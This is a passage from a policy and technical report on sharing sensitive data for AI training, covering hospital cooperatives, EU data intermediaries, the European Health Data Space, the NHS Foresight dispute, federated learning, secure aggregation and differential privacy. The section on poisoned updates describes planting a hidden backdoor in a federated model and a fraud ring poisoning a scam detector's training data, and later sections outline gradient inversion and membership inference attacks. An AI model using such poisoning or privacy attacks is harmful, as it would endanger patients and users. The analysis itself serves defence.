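In case A, a cooperative of the three hospitals would be much easier to set up than a cooperative of their patients. It would need three signatures, and the hospitals already have the scans, lawyers and IT staff. The closest precedent is the Credit Union Data Exchange, which several American credit unions and two partner organisations formed in 2023. Each credit union uploads data through its own secure system, and the exchange removes identifying details and combines the data. Approved outsiders can pay for access, and the credit unions share what remains after costs. Only credit union leaders sit on the board. One of the founding partners wrote the published description, which includes no results.

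Munich, with 40,000 of the 100,000 scans, might want votes in proportion to its contribution. Under simple majority rule, this would work the same as one vote each, because any two hospitals hold more than half of the scans and could outvote the third. Under a two-thirds majority, Munich and Boston, which together hold 75%, could overrule Lyon, but nobody could overrule Munich or Boston. The fairest arrangement is probably one vote each for everyday business and unanimity for any new use of the scans or the model, so that each hospital could block the developer's second model.

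The cooperative could also answer Perry and colleagues' objection by owning the model and hiring the developer to train it. The developer would want something in return, such as a licence to sell the tumour detector to other hospitals, and the members could vote on those terms.

Patients would have less protection in a cooperative of hospitals than in a trust that names them as beneficiaries. Customers of a credit union elect its board, so they have an indirect say in the data exchange, but patients do not generally elect the people who run their hospital. Three hospitals could vote unanimously for a cheap software deal that their patients would hate. As in a trust, patients would need seats on the board, and a veto over commercial uses would reduce the risk further.

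Working across borders would add costs. EU law provides a European Cooperative Society for members in different EU countries, but Boston might have to take part through a separate contract. MIDATA plans to expand through national cooperatives that share one platform under common rules. SPHN (2025), a Swiss health research network, reports that joint projects can be complex and unattractive even within one country because each institution follows its own data rules. As with a trust, the cost of a cooperative would be hard to justify for a single model, and a contract with the same voting rules would probably be enough.

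## What have European governments built for sharing sensitive data?

Trusts and cooperatives have to recruit their contributors, while governments can set rules for everyone at once. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates intermediaries that help people and companies share data voluntarily. By contrast, the European Health Data Space, created by Regulation 2025/327, will let public bodies grant access to health records even if the hospital that holds them objects.

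### Neutral intermediaries

A data intermediary connects data holders with people who want to use the data, for example by running a marketplace where farms sell crop data. The Data Governance Act also covers cooperatives that negotiate for their members, but not cloud storage, email or data analysis, as PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025) explains.

An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts work, and may then operate throughout the EU. It can display an official logo if the authority confirms that it follows the rules, which are meant to keep it neutral. According to the European Commission, it may charge for its service, but may not sell the data or use it to develop its own products. It must keep the service in a separate legal entity from its other business, and its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys anything else from it.

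In case A, these rules would stop the developer from acting as the intermediary, because it wants to build a product from the scans. An independent company could store the scans and log each training run. Unlike a trustee, it would not have to consider whether a second model was good for patients, because its customers would be hospitals. The act requires an intermediary to act in people's best interest only when it helps them exercise their own data rights.

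In their opinion on the draft law, as quoted by PONT Data&Privacy, the EU's data protection authorities said that notification "does not provide for a sufficiently rigorous screening procedure".

### Why so few have registered

Before the act, the Commission expected the European market to include 100 to 150 intermediaries. The register listed 11 at the end of 2024, 24 in late June 2025, 27 that November and 33 by May 2026. Twenty-two of the 33 were in France or the Netherlands, and none was in Germany or Ireland. An intermediary registered elsewhere could still serve both the Munich hospital and the Dublin developer.

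Slow governments explain part of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that the Commission opened proceedings in May 2024 against 18 member states that had not notified it of a supervising authority, and that six still had not done so in November 2025. The Netherlands chose its authority in November 2024, and by the following June it had eight of the 13 intermediaries that joined the EU register in those six months. But the register then grew by only nine in almost a year, so late authorities cannot account for most of the gap.

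Intermediaries also complain about the cost of a separate legal entity. The Commission's staff put it at about €40,000 a year, plus a small one-off fee, for a service with fixed costs of about €250,000. One mid-sized company said that splitting off its intermediary business would cost it more than €1 million. The staff calculated that dropping the requirement would increase the number of intermediaries by 14% to 24%, which meant 21 to 36 newcomers in a market of 150. But the register had 27 entries at the time, and the same increase would add only four to six. On the Commission's assumptions, then, this cost explains little of the shortfall.

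The most convincing explanation is that neutral intermediaries struggle to make money. Companies told the Commission almost unanimously that they could not find a sound business model without selling extra services. Those surveyed for an evaluation of the act said that its limits on enriching data and analysing it across sectors held them back. The experts Nicole and colleagues interviewed thought much the same of data cooperatives.

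However, companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame them. Weak demand would produce the same complaints, and the staff paper acknowledges that few people have heard of such services. Two hospitals that already trust each other, for example, can sign a contract and avoid the fee.

The register also misses some intermediaries. The act exempts services that only a closed group uses, and the French authority told the Commission that companies appeared to be using this exemption to avoid their obligations.

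### Donated data

Under the act, "data altruism" means people or companies voluntarily giving data for a purpose of general interest, such as health care, climate policy or scientific research. A patient might donate her scans to a charity that lends them to cancer researchers. Such a charity can register if it is non-profit, is legally independent of any business and keeps its altruism work separate from its other activities, according to Suomi.fi, the Finnish government's service portal. It may then call itself a recognised data altruism organisation and use an EU logo.

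The regulatory news service MLex reported in *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) that only one organisation had registered by May 2025. It was probably DATALOG, a Barcelona association that the Spanish government's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* lists as registered in February 2024. Recognised organisations were supposed to follow a Commission rulebook on matters such as security, but the Commission gave up on writing it in May 2025.

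When the Commission asked the public what held back altruistic sharing, people most often cited administrative or legal complexity, followed by low trust and a lack of lasting funding. Non-profits also have little reason to register, because they can already collect data with people's consent, and registration adds a logo that few donors would recognise. Salus Coop was collecting data with consent in Barcelona years before the act existed.

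### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving the remaining rules into the Data Act, a separate EU law on access to data. Notification would become voluntary for intermediaries, and they would no longer need a separate legal entity. The proposal would also remove the rulebook for altruism organisations and governments' duty to report on their altruism policies. The Commission's staff admitted that these changes could reduce oversight and people's trust, but expected the effects to be limited because the market is small.

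The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text that the governments' negotiators discussed in mid-2026, keeps registration voluntary. It replaces legal separation with functional separation, so an intermediary could be a department of a larger company. It also bars a service from registering if only a closed group uses it and that group alone decides who may join. A shared store for the three hospitals in case A or the three developers in case B would probably be ineligible.

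On 21 October 2026, the governments agreed a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data under the GDPR. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany's objections mostly concern cookie rules, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report with new rules on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in October the political groups were still far apart on the package as a whole, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Data Governance Act stays in force until the Parliament and the governments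 agree on a text.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposes the package. In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus*, it warns of a "trust gap" in which people would see an official label and share their data, even though the obligations behind the label had been weakened. It adds that functional separation is harder to audit than legal separation, so a dominant platform could run an intermediary in-house and keep its conflicts of interest. It wants registration to remain compulsory.

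EDRi is right that data intermediaries should be separate companies. A separate company has its own directors and accounts, whereas an auditor checking whether one department had looked at another's data would have to rely on the company's internal access logs. EDRi's case for compulsory registration is weaker, because registration is already compulsory and only 33 intermediaries have registered. EDRi itself observes that most data sharing happens through other channels. It may be better to make registration voluntary and hold intermediaries that register to strict rules.

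### Health records by permit

Intermediaries and altruism organisations can only handle data that somebody has chosen to share. The European Health Data Space removes that condition for health data. Research and similar uses are called "secondary use" in the regulation, because the records were first made for treating patients. Suppose the developer in case A applied through a European subsidiary for scans from Munich and Lyon. The process would have five steps.

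1. Each hospital describes its datasets to a national health data access body, which publishes a catalogue.
2. The developer applies to the access body. It explains what it wants to do, which data it needs and how it will protect them. One application can cover both countries, but each country's body rules on its own data.
3. The body checks that the purpose is on the regulation's list and that the developer is not asking for more data than it needs. It has three months to decide and can take three more. The permit names the data, the purpose and a duration of up to ten years.
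4. The body requests the scans from the hospitals, which normally have three months to supply them. If anonymous data would not be enough, the developer gets data with codes in place of names.
5. The developer trains its model in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what users do. It can take out only results that contain no personal data.

Article 53 of the regulation lists the permitted purposes, including public health, official statistics, teaching and health research. Health research expressly covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices and AI systems, as long as the work is meant to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

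Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to refuse them insurance, to raise their premiums or to decide whether to offer them a job. It also forbids using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. An access body can withdraw a permit and bar the offender from access for up to five years. The fine for using data for a forbidden purpose can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

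These rules would protect the hospitals' patients from insurers more firmly than most contracts could. But Article 54 governs the use of the data, so it is less clear that it would stop the developer from selling an insurer a model lawfully trained on that data.

Patients' records can be used without their consent, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. The opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so it does not remove a patient's scans from a project already under way. National law may let public bodies use the records of people who have opted out, in limited circumstances and for important reasons of public interest.

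The hospitals lose more control than the patients do. They could not refuse the developer because they disliked its business, and they would have no vote on a second model, which would need a new permit from the access body. A hospital can object that the scans would reveal trade secrets, but the access body decides what to do about it. Requiring hospitals to share at least brings in the holders with the best data, who have the least reason to join a trust or a cooperative.

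Taking a trained model out of a secure environment is harder than taking out a table of averages, because the model may have memorised personal data. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, funded nine pilot projects in 2022. Its review of them found that the potential for attackers to identify people through trained models "remains largely unknown", and DARE UK later funded tools to help staff check what researchers take out. An access body would have to be satisfied that the tumour detector contained no personal data before the hospitals could use it.

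The European Health Data Space's rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including hospital records, and from 2031 for some others, such as genetic data, so they have no track record yet. Finland has run a national permit authority for health and social data, called Findata, since 2020, which at least shows that a state can operate such a system. The European Health Data Space won't help in case B because it covers only health data.

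### Foresight

England's National Health Service (NHS) already trains models in a secure environment. One of them, Foresight, works like a phone's autocomplete, but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* explains that the data and the trained model both stayed inside the environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

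The records included data that the NHS had collected from family doctors' practices for research on Covid-19. In June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that nobody had told it about this use. It asked NHS England, the body that runs the service, to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Family doctors are the legal controllers of their patients' records, and the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

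NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It told Digital Health News that the researchers were working under a data sharing agreement, which a group of doctors' representatives had reviewed. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) disputed this in a complaint to the regulator, saying that the doctors' representatives should have reviewed the project and had not. Both accounts could be true if the representatives had approved a general agreement with a consortium of researchers and never saw this project.

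The disagreement is about what counts as Covid research. NHS England describes Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic. The researchers hoped to extend it later to uses unrelated to Covid, which implies that they thought the existing work was within scope. The doctors' bodies had reason to doubt this, because a model that learns to predict more than 40,000 types of medical event has learned about much more than Covid, whatever its first application.

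Neither the data protection officer nor the regulator, the ICO, seems to have published a finding on whether the training was lawful. When the ICO answered a request in September 2025 for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, it withheld part of the information. In July 2026 NHS England's page still described the project as paused, but nobody had edited the page for a year. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) complains that Health Data Research UK, which helped the researchers get access, "faces no consequences". It also says that the project's paper contains no evidence that the model succeeded.

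The problem with Foresight was that the doctors responsible for some of the records learned of the project only after the training, when a pause could no longer undo it. Unlike in the UK Biobank case, there is no sign that any record left the environment.

The European Health Data Space would remove part of this dispute, because the regulation lists training algorithms as a purpose and access bodies must publish information about the permits they grant. A permit still covers only the purpose the applicant stated, so a team with a permit for Covid research would face the same question if it trained a general model. Doctors would have less power to object, since they could not withhold the records.

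## How does federated training work, and what does it protect?

In federated training, data holders keep their records and send out only changes to the model. By contrast, the NHS had to bring together the records of 57 million people before researchers could train Foresight.

Google researchers published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. They developed it for mobile phones, whose users' data was too sensitive to gather in one place (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). Hospitals and companies now use versions of it with far fewer participants, each holding far more data.

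### One round of training

In case A, a round would have four steps.

1. A central server sends the current model to Munich, Lyon and Boston.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, perhaps going through all of them once.
3. Each hospital sends its copy's new parameters to the server and keeps the scans.
4. The server averages the three sets of parameters and sends the result back for the next round.

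The average gives each hospital a weight equal to its share of the scans:

w = (n₁ ÷ n) × w₁ + (n₂ ÷ n) × w₂ + (n₃ ÷ n) × w₃

Here w₁ is a parameter's value after training at the first hospital, n₁ is the number of scans there, and n is the total number of scans. Munich has 40,000 of the 100,000 scans, so its weight is 0.40. Lyon's weight is 0.25 and Boston's is 0.35.

Suppose the model had only one parameter, and training moved it to 0.80 in Munich, 0.60 in Lyon and 0.70 in Boston. The server would set the parameter to the weighted average, 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.245 = 0.715. All three hospitals would start the next round from 0.715. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each.

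If each hospital took a single training step per round, using all its scans, the averaged model would be exactly what one step on all 100,000 scans would have produced. But training takes thousands of steps, and sending the model back and forth after each one is slow, so hospitals usually take many steps between averages. Their copies then drift apart, especially if their patients or scanners differ. This drift may be one reason why training on pooled images beat federated training in the study of dental X-rays.

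Someone also has to choose the weights. Weighting the sites equally would give 0.70 in this example and bring the model closer to what Lyon's scans suggest. In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies trained a model together, compared several weighting schemes and found that counting every data point equally worked best for the shared model. Such a model may still serve a small site badly. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that federated training can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy.

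### What an update can reveal

The scans stay in the hospital, but the hospital calculates its update from them. A very simple model might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a parameter and add up the results. If a hospital trains this model on one scan, each parameter changes in proportion to the brightness of its pixel, so the update is a faint copy of the scan. Real models are more complicated and an update usually blends many scans, but an attacker who has the model and the update can sometimes reconstruct the images. Researchers call this gradient inversion, after the gradient, which is the set of numbers a training program uses to adjust the parameters.

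Studies disagree about how dangerous sharing model updates is. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 just by observing the updates from a single training step. Earlier attacks of this kind had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model.

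*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It found that a server that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can would probably fail to reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised models, even if an update came from only one image. Three of the paper's five authors work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software. The attacks they tested search for an image that would have produced the observed update. The newer attack works differently, so their result does not rule it out.

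The number of training steps behind each update probably matters most. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites researchers who argue that large batches and repeated local training make reconstructions less accurate. A hospital that trains on 25,000 scans before sending an update is therefore much safer than one that sends an update after every 100. Updates to language models can also expose sensitive passages, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), so an update in case B might reveal part of a scam message or the name of its intended victim.

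Even without reconstructing any data, an attacker who already has a record may be able to tell whether it was in the training data. This is called membership inference. With access to one company's update, the MELLODDY researchers could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's data. A rival could use this to learn which drugs the company was working on. In case A, someone who had a copy of a patient's scan could learn that the patient had been treated in Lyon.

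### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the total of the updates, so secure aggregation hides each update by adding a random number, called a mask, to it. The masks cancel out when the server adds the masked updates together.

Suppose each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a number. Munich and Lyon choose 5, Munich and Boston choose 2, and Lyon and Boston choose 7. In each pair, the hospital named first adds the number and the other subtracts it. Munich's mask is 5 + 2 = 7, Lyon's is −5 + 7 = 2 and Boston's is −2 − 7 = −9. Each hospital multiplies its parameter by its weight, adds its mask and sends the result.

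| Hospital | Weighted value | Mask | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.320 | 7 | 7.320 |
| Lyon | 0.150 | 2 | 2.150 |
| Boston | 0.245 | −9 | −8.755 |
| Total | 0.715 | 0 | 0.715 |

The server gets the right average without learning that Lyon's value was 0.60. Real systems choose the masks from such a wide range that a masked number reveals nothing about the original value. MELLODDY added another mask that only the companies could remove, so the server could not read the total either.

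The method gives less protection to three hospitals than to ten drug companies. Munich and Boston could together subtract their own contributions from 0.715, find that Lyon sent 0.15, and divide by 0.25 to get 0.60. In MELLODDY, nine companies would have had to collude to work out the tenth's contribution.

If Lyon loses its connection during a round, the remaining masks no longer cancel. Standard versions of the method include a way to recover, but MELLODDY removed it and required every company to stay connected. Oldenhof and colleagues also point out that an attacker could work out which molecules belong to a company by comparing the model before and after that company joins or leaves. They suggest letting members join or leave only in groups. Three hospitals could hardly follow this rule, because if two left, the third would have nobody to train with.

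### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides which hospital a scan came from, but the combined update and the finished model still depend on the scans. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. The training program caps each record's influence on an update, then adds enough random noise to mask what remains.

The definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes an extra record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

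Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability, given the random noise, and e is about 2.718. Any result must be almost equally likely with or without the extra record. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases that break this limit. For 100,000 scans, a careful designer might set δ at one in a million.

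Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer's scan was in the training data, and then studies the finished model. Ignoring δ, the insurer can become at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees almost nothing, although the actual leak may be much smaller.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has ten scans and the guarantee covers each scan separately with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the patient has an ε of 10. A novelist in case B who sent hundreds of messages would have the same problem. Designers can avoid this by capping the influence of each person, or even each hospital, but then they have to add more noise.

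Noise makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases. If the noise changes every count by about 20, a pattern that appears in 25,000 patients will still be detectable, but one that appears in 30 may not be. For a tumour detector, those 30 patients may be the reason for pooling the data. The MELLODDY researchers rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), an account of lessons mainly from US national laboratories, reports that several teams are developing methods that lose less accuracy. So far the teams have tested them in controlled settings, not on large systems in everyday use. The hospitals would have to measure the loss of accuracy on their own scans before choosing ε, and should publish that value, because "differentially private" means little without it.

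### Poisoned updates and unwelcome uses

Neither defence stops a hospital from sending a faulty or malicious update. Suppose a software error made Boston send 8.00 instead of 0.70. The average would be 0.32 + 0.15 + 2.80 = 3.27, and the model would be useless. With secure aggregation, the server could not see which hospital had caused this. A cap on each hospital's influence would limit the damage, but a deliberate attacker could stay below it and still plant a hidden flaw, such as making the model report no tumour when a scan carries a certain mark. Hospitals can test each new version on scans they kept out of training, which catches crude errors but probably not hidden flaws.

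The MELLODDY researchers decided not to defend against deliberate poisoning. They argued that a company that sabotaged the model would lose more accuracy than the others, so no company that wanted a good model had a reason to do it. The same argument works for the three hospitals but is weaker in case B, because fraudsters write much of the training data. A fraud ring could send thousands of harmless messages that resemble its scams, in the hope that developers label them harmless and the detector learns to ignore the real scams. All three developers could then send poisoned updates without knowing it.

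These defences also don't stop a model from being used for a purpose its contributors would object to. Suppose the hospitals train the tumour detector as planned, and the developer then licenses it to an insurer that runs it on applicants' scans. Even if every training scan stays in its hospital and the masks and noise work as intended, the insurer can use what the model learned from those patients to charge other people more. Whether contributors can restrict the use of a finished model is a separate question.

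### MELLODDY and the brain tumour study

Ten drug companies took part in MELLODDY, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Each wanted better predictions of how molecules behave in laboratory tests, but treated its own test results as trade secrets. Together they had more than 2.6 billion data points on more than 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2022).

The companies split the model into two parts. They jointly trained a common part that learned general features of molecules. Each company also had a part that it never shared, which turned those features into predictions for its own tests. The companies could therefore learn from one another without revealing which tests they ran.

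All ten companies got better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared model typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% at estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own scores for classification at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.712. The models also made confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules. In the last year, the companies spent about $1.2 million on computing.

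The gains were uneven. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan says that companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed a little gained more. This fits the pattern in the hospital studies, where centres with good data of their own had less to gain. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, now suggests that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it. Even so, MELLODDY has a better record than any data trust or cooperative: all ten companies planned to use the models in their own research, and there seem to be no reports of leaked data.

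The Federated Tumor Segmentation study is closer to case A. In *Federated Learning Enables Big Data for Rare Cancer Boundary Detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. They used 25,256 scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Of those sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers, 16 had already published their data, and six stayed out of training so that the researchers could test the model on new patients.

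The sites started from a model trained on the public data, which covered only 231 patients. In each round, every site trained the model on its own training scans once and sent the resulting parameters to a server at the University of Pennsylvania, which averaged them. The server ran the calculations on secure hardware designed to keep even its operators from seeing the sites' parameters. The researchers stopped after 73 rounds because they had seen no meaningful improvement since round 42.

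The models were scored on how closely their tumour outlines overlapped with outlines made by experts. For the part of the tumour that surgeons would remove, the final model scored 33% higher than the starting model at the participating sites and 27% higher at the six unseen sites. For the whole tumour, it scored 16% higher in both groups, although the paper's abstract gives 23%. The starting model had scored 0.62 for the surgical part at the participating sites, so a 33% gain implies about 0.82.

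The starting model had been trained on data from very few patients, so these numbers mainly show that more data helps. The researchers did not compare their model with one trained on all the scans in one place, which would have required the copying they wanted to avoid. Some of the researchers had found almost no difference between the two methods in earlier, smaller studies. Several authors worked for Intel, which supplied the software and may profit if others adopt the method.

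In the study, every site still had to prepare its scans in the same way, and expert clinicians had to outline the tumours by hand. In case A, labelling the scans inside each hospital would remove the risk of an outside labelling company's employee keeping 5,000 of Lyon's scans, but Lyon would have to find radiologists with time to do it.

### Federations in 2025 and 2026

The Cancer AI Alliance brings together four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber in Boston, Fred Hutch in Seattle, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. It has $40 million in funding, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*, and support from technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The centres announced the alliance in October 2024 and spent a year building the platform. The platform covered more than a million patients and eight research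 projects when it opened in October 2025, Dana-Farber reported. One project studies rare brain tumours, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025).

Fred Hutch (2026) describes a project to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiotherapy. Researchers develop the model on Fred Hutch's own data, then send it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on data from about 70% of its patients, with names removed, and returns the new parameters. A server combines these, and each centre tests the resulting model on the remaining 30%. Healthtech Analytics' *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research* reports that the platform also answers researchers' questions about the data, but withholds any answer based on fewer than five patients.

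In March 2026 the project's leader, Clemens Grassberger, hoped to have a model running within months, but he was cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over 15 years. The alliance's researchers have shown a graph that compares patients' survival on two drugs using data from all four centres, but they don't seem to have published any results yet from a model they trained together.

The US National Cancer Institute is building a smaller network, which it presented as FLAIMME in *Federated Foundational Models* (2026). After a pilot with two hospitals and a connection test with three cancer centres, it is paying four centres in 2026 to adapt MedGemma, a medical model from Google, to match patients with clinical trials. The centres exchange small add-ons to the model, which are quicker to send than the whole model.

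Drug companies have gone furthest with federated training. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab if they let Lilly train the models on their data. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and that Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. Five companies are running a pilot on antibodies and similar drugs. In a separate project, five companies trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the drugs bound to them. The software supplier, Apheris, states in *Federated Learning* that the result beat both the public version and any model trained by one party alone. Apheris sells the service, and outsiders would struggle to check its claim because the companies' data is secret.

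The largest computing experiments come from the US national laboratories. Kotevska and colleagues describe how researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on four supercomputers, using more than 1,700 graphics processors. Each site had data on a different area of chemistry. Over eight rounds, the model's average error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it beat every model trained at a single site. The data was public, so the experiment tested the engineering but not the trust between the sites. Three other laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons, practised on recent scientific papers before training models on restricted data that they could not send to one another.

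Kotevska and colleagues found that federations most often failed because people and institutions did not coordinate, and rarely because of the training itself. Contracts and legal approvals took longer than computing, especially in health care. They also say that model updates can leak sensitive information, and that nobody has yet shown how to measure the leak on very large systems in real use. Almost all their evidence comes from laboratories under one government department, with similar security rules and often the same software, so three hospitals in three countries would probably find coordination harder.

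### Why federation needs an institution

Federated training is a method for training a model across participants, but it doesn't determine which model to train, who may use it or what happens when the participants have a dispute.

In case A, the developer would write a program that runs on Lyon's computers with access to Lyon's scans. The program could hide copies of the scans in its updates. Even if it didn't, it could train a model that Lyon never agreed to. Lyon therefore needs to know what each version does before running it. MELLODDY hired an outside firm to audit its platform, and at least three companies had to review any later change to the code. Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which reviewers digitally sign each program and each site decides whose signatures to trust. A small hospital could then rely on a reviewer it chose instead of checking every program itself.

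In *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)*, Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026) go further and propose putting the permission itself into software. Each request to train would carry a signed permit that states the task, the time limit and who authorised it, and the hospital's computer would refuse any request without one. An auditor could later see who had allowed a run. The permits also treat the model's predictions and scores separately, so joining a federation does not automatically give a member access to everything it produces. Fenoglio and Treleaven have tried this only on a standard set of handwritten digits. People would still have to agree on who may sign the permits.

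Someone must also run the server and hold the finished model. If the developer does both, it sees every unmasked update and holds the model, so the hospitals control little beyond their scans. MELLODDY had Owkin, a technology company, run the central server, while each drug company kept its data in an account it managed itself. An independent operator matters even more for the hospitals, because secure aggregation is weak with three members. The operator could be the trustee or cooperative from the earlier designs, or a company that all three hospitals hire.

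Disputes over money and quality will follow. If the hospitals sell the model, Munich may want 40% of the income because it supplied 40% of the scans, while Lyon may argue that its unusual patients improved the model more. Secure aggregation hides the updates that would help settle this. The National Cancer Institute's network is preparing for such problems with a member agreement, rules for individual transactions and bylaws for its committees, according to the institute's *Federated Learning*. The bylaws were still unfinished in 2026, after the network had trained and tested models in its pilot.

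Federation makes it easy to leave. Lyon can disconnect its computers at any time without relying on anyone else to delete its 25,000 scans, though the model will keep what it learned from them. Fewer records also cross borders, but the updates themselves may count as personal data sent abroad under the GDPR.

In case B, the developers would first have to agree on what counts as a fraud request. If Dublin labels every fake invoice as fraud and another developer labels only those sent to real victims, the average of their models will reflect neither rule. Once they agreed, they could train a detector that recognises the wording of scams across all three services. It could not show that one ring had opened accounts with all three, because the three sets of accounts would never be combined on one computer. To find the ring, the developers would have to compare account details, which means sharing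 records about identifiable people.

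## Can contributors limit a model after it is trained?

Federated training lets Lyon keep its scans, but the finished model is a file that people can copy, sell or adapt. To limit it, the hospitals can write terms in advance, control where it runs, try to remove what it learned from a particular hospital, or hope that a regulator steps in. The risk to patients depends on what the model retains from their records.

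### What a trained model keeps

A model's parameters mostly hold general patterns, such as how the edge of a tumour tends to look, but they can also hold particular training examples. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the parameters store a piece of training data in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Researchers usually count a passage as extracted only if it has at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Cooper disputes another paper's claim that some language models could reproduce up to 90% of a copyrighted book, because that paper counted matches of only five words.

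Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that assigned a 90% probability to each correct token would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, and could reproduce the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from its opening words. A low average across books therefore does not rule out that a model has memorised a particular one.

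A tumour detector does not output scans, so the main worry for patients is membership inference, which means working out whose records were used to train it. For *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and attacked them using only their outputs. The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Averaged over all patients, it did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it succeeded almost every time. On one set of skin images, no patients were at this extreme risk with the smallest model, but about one in ten were with a much larger one.

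Unusual patients were more exposed to the attack. Mammograms with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the dataset as a whole. Federated training does not help, because the attack targets the finished model. Differential privacy does help, but Knolle and colleagues found that it has to cover all of a patient's records together to protect everyone.

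*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) is more reassuring. It found no statistically significant difference between how one health-records model behaved on records from patients in its training data and on records from other patients. But it compared 10,000 samples as a group, which can hide the few patients at high risk. To check whether a patient's data was used, an attacker needs at least part of that patient's record. Confirming this would reveal little if the dataset was drawn from the general population, but it would reveal the diagnosis if every scan in the dataset came from a cancer patient.

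### When the law treats a model as personal data

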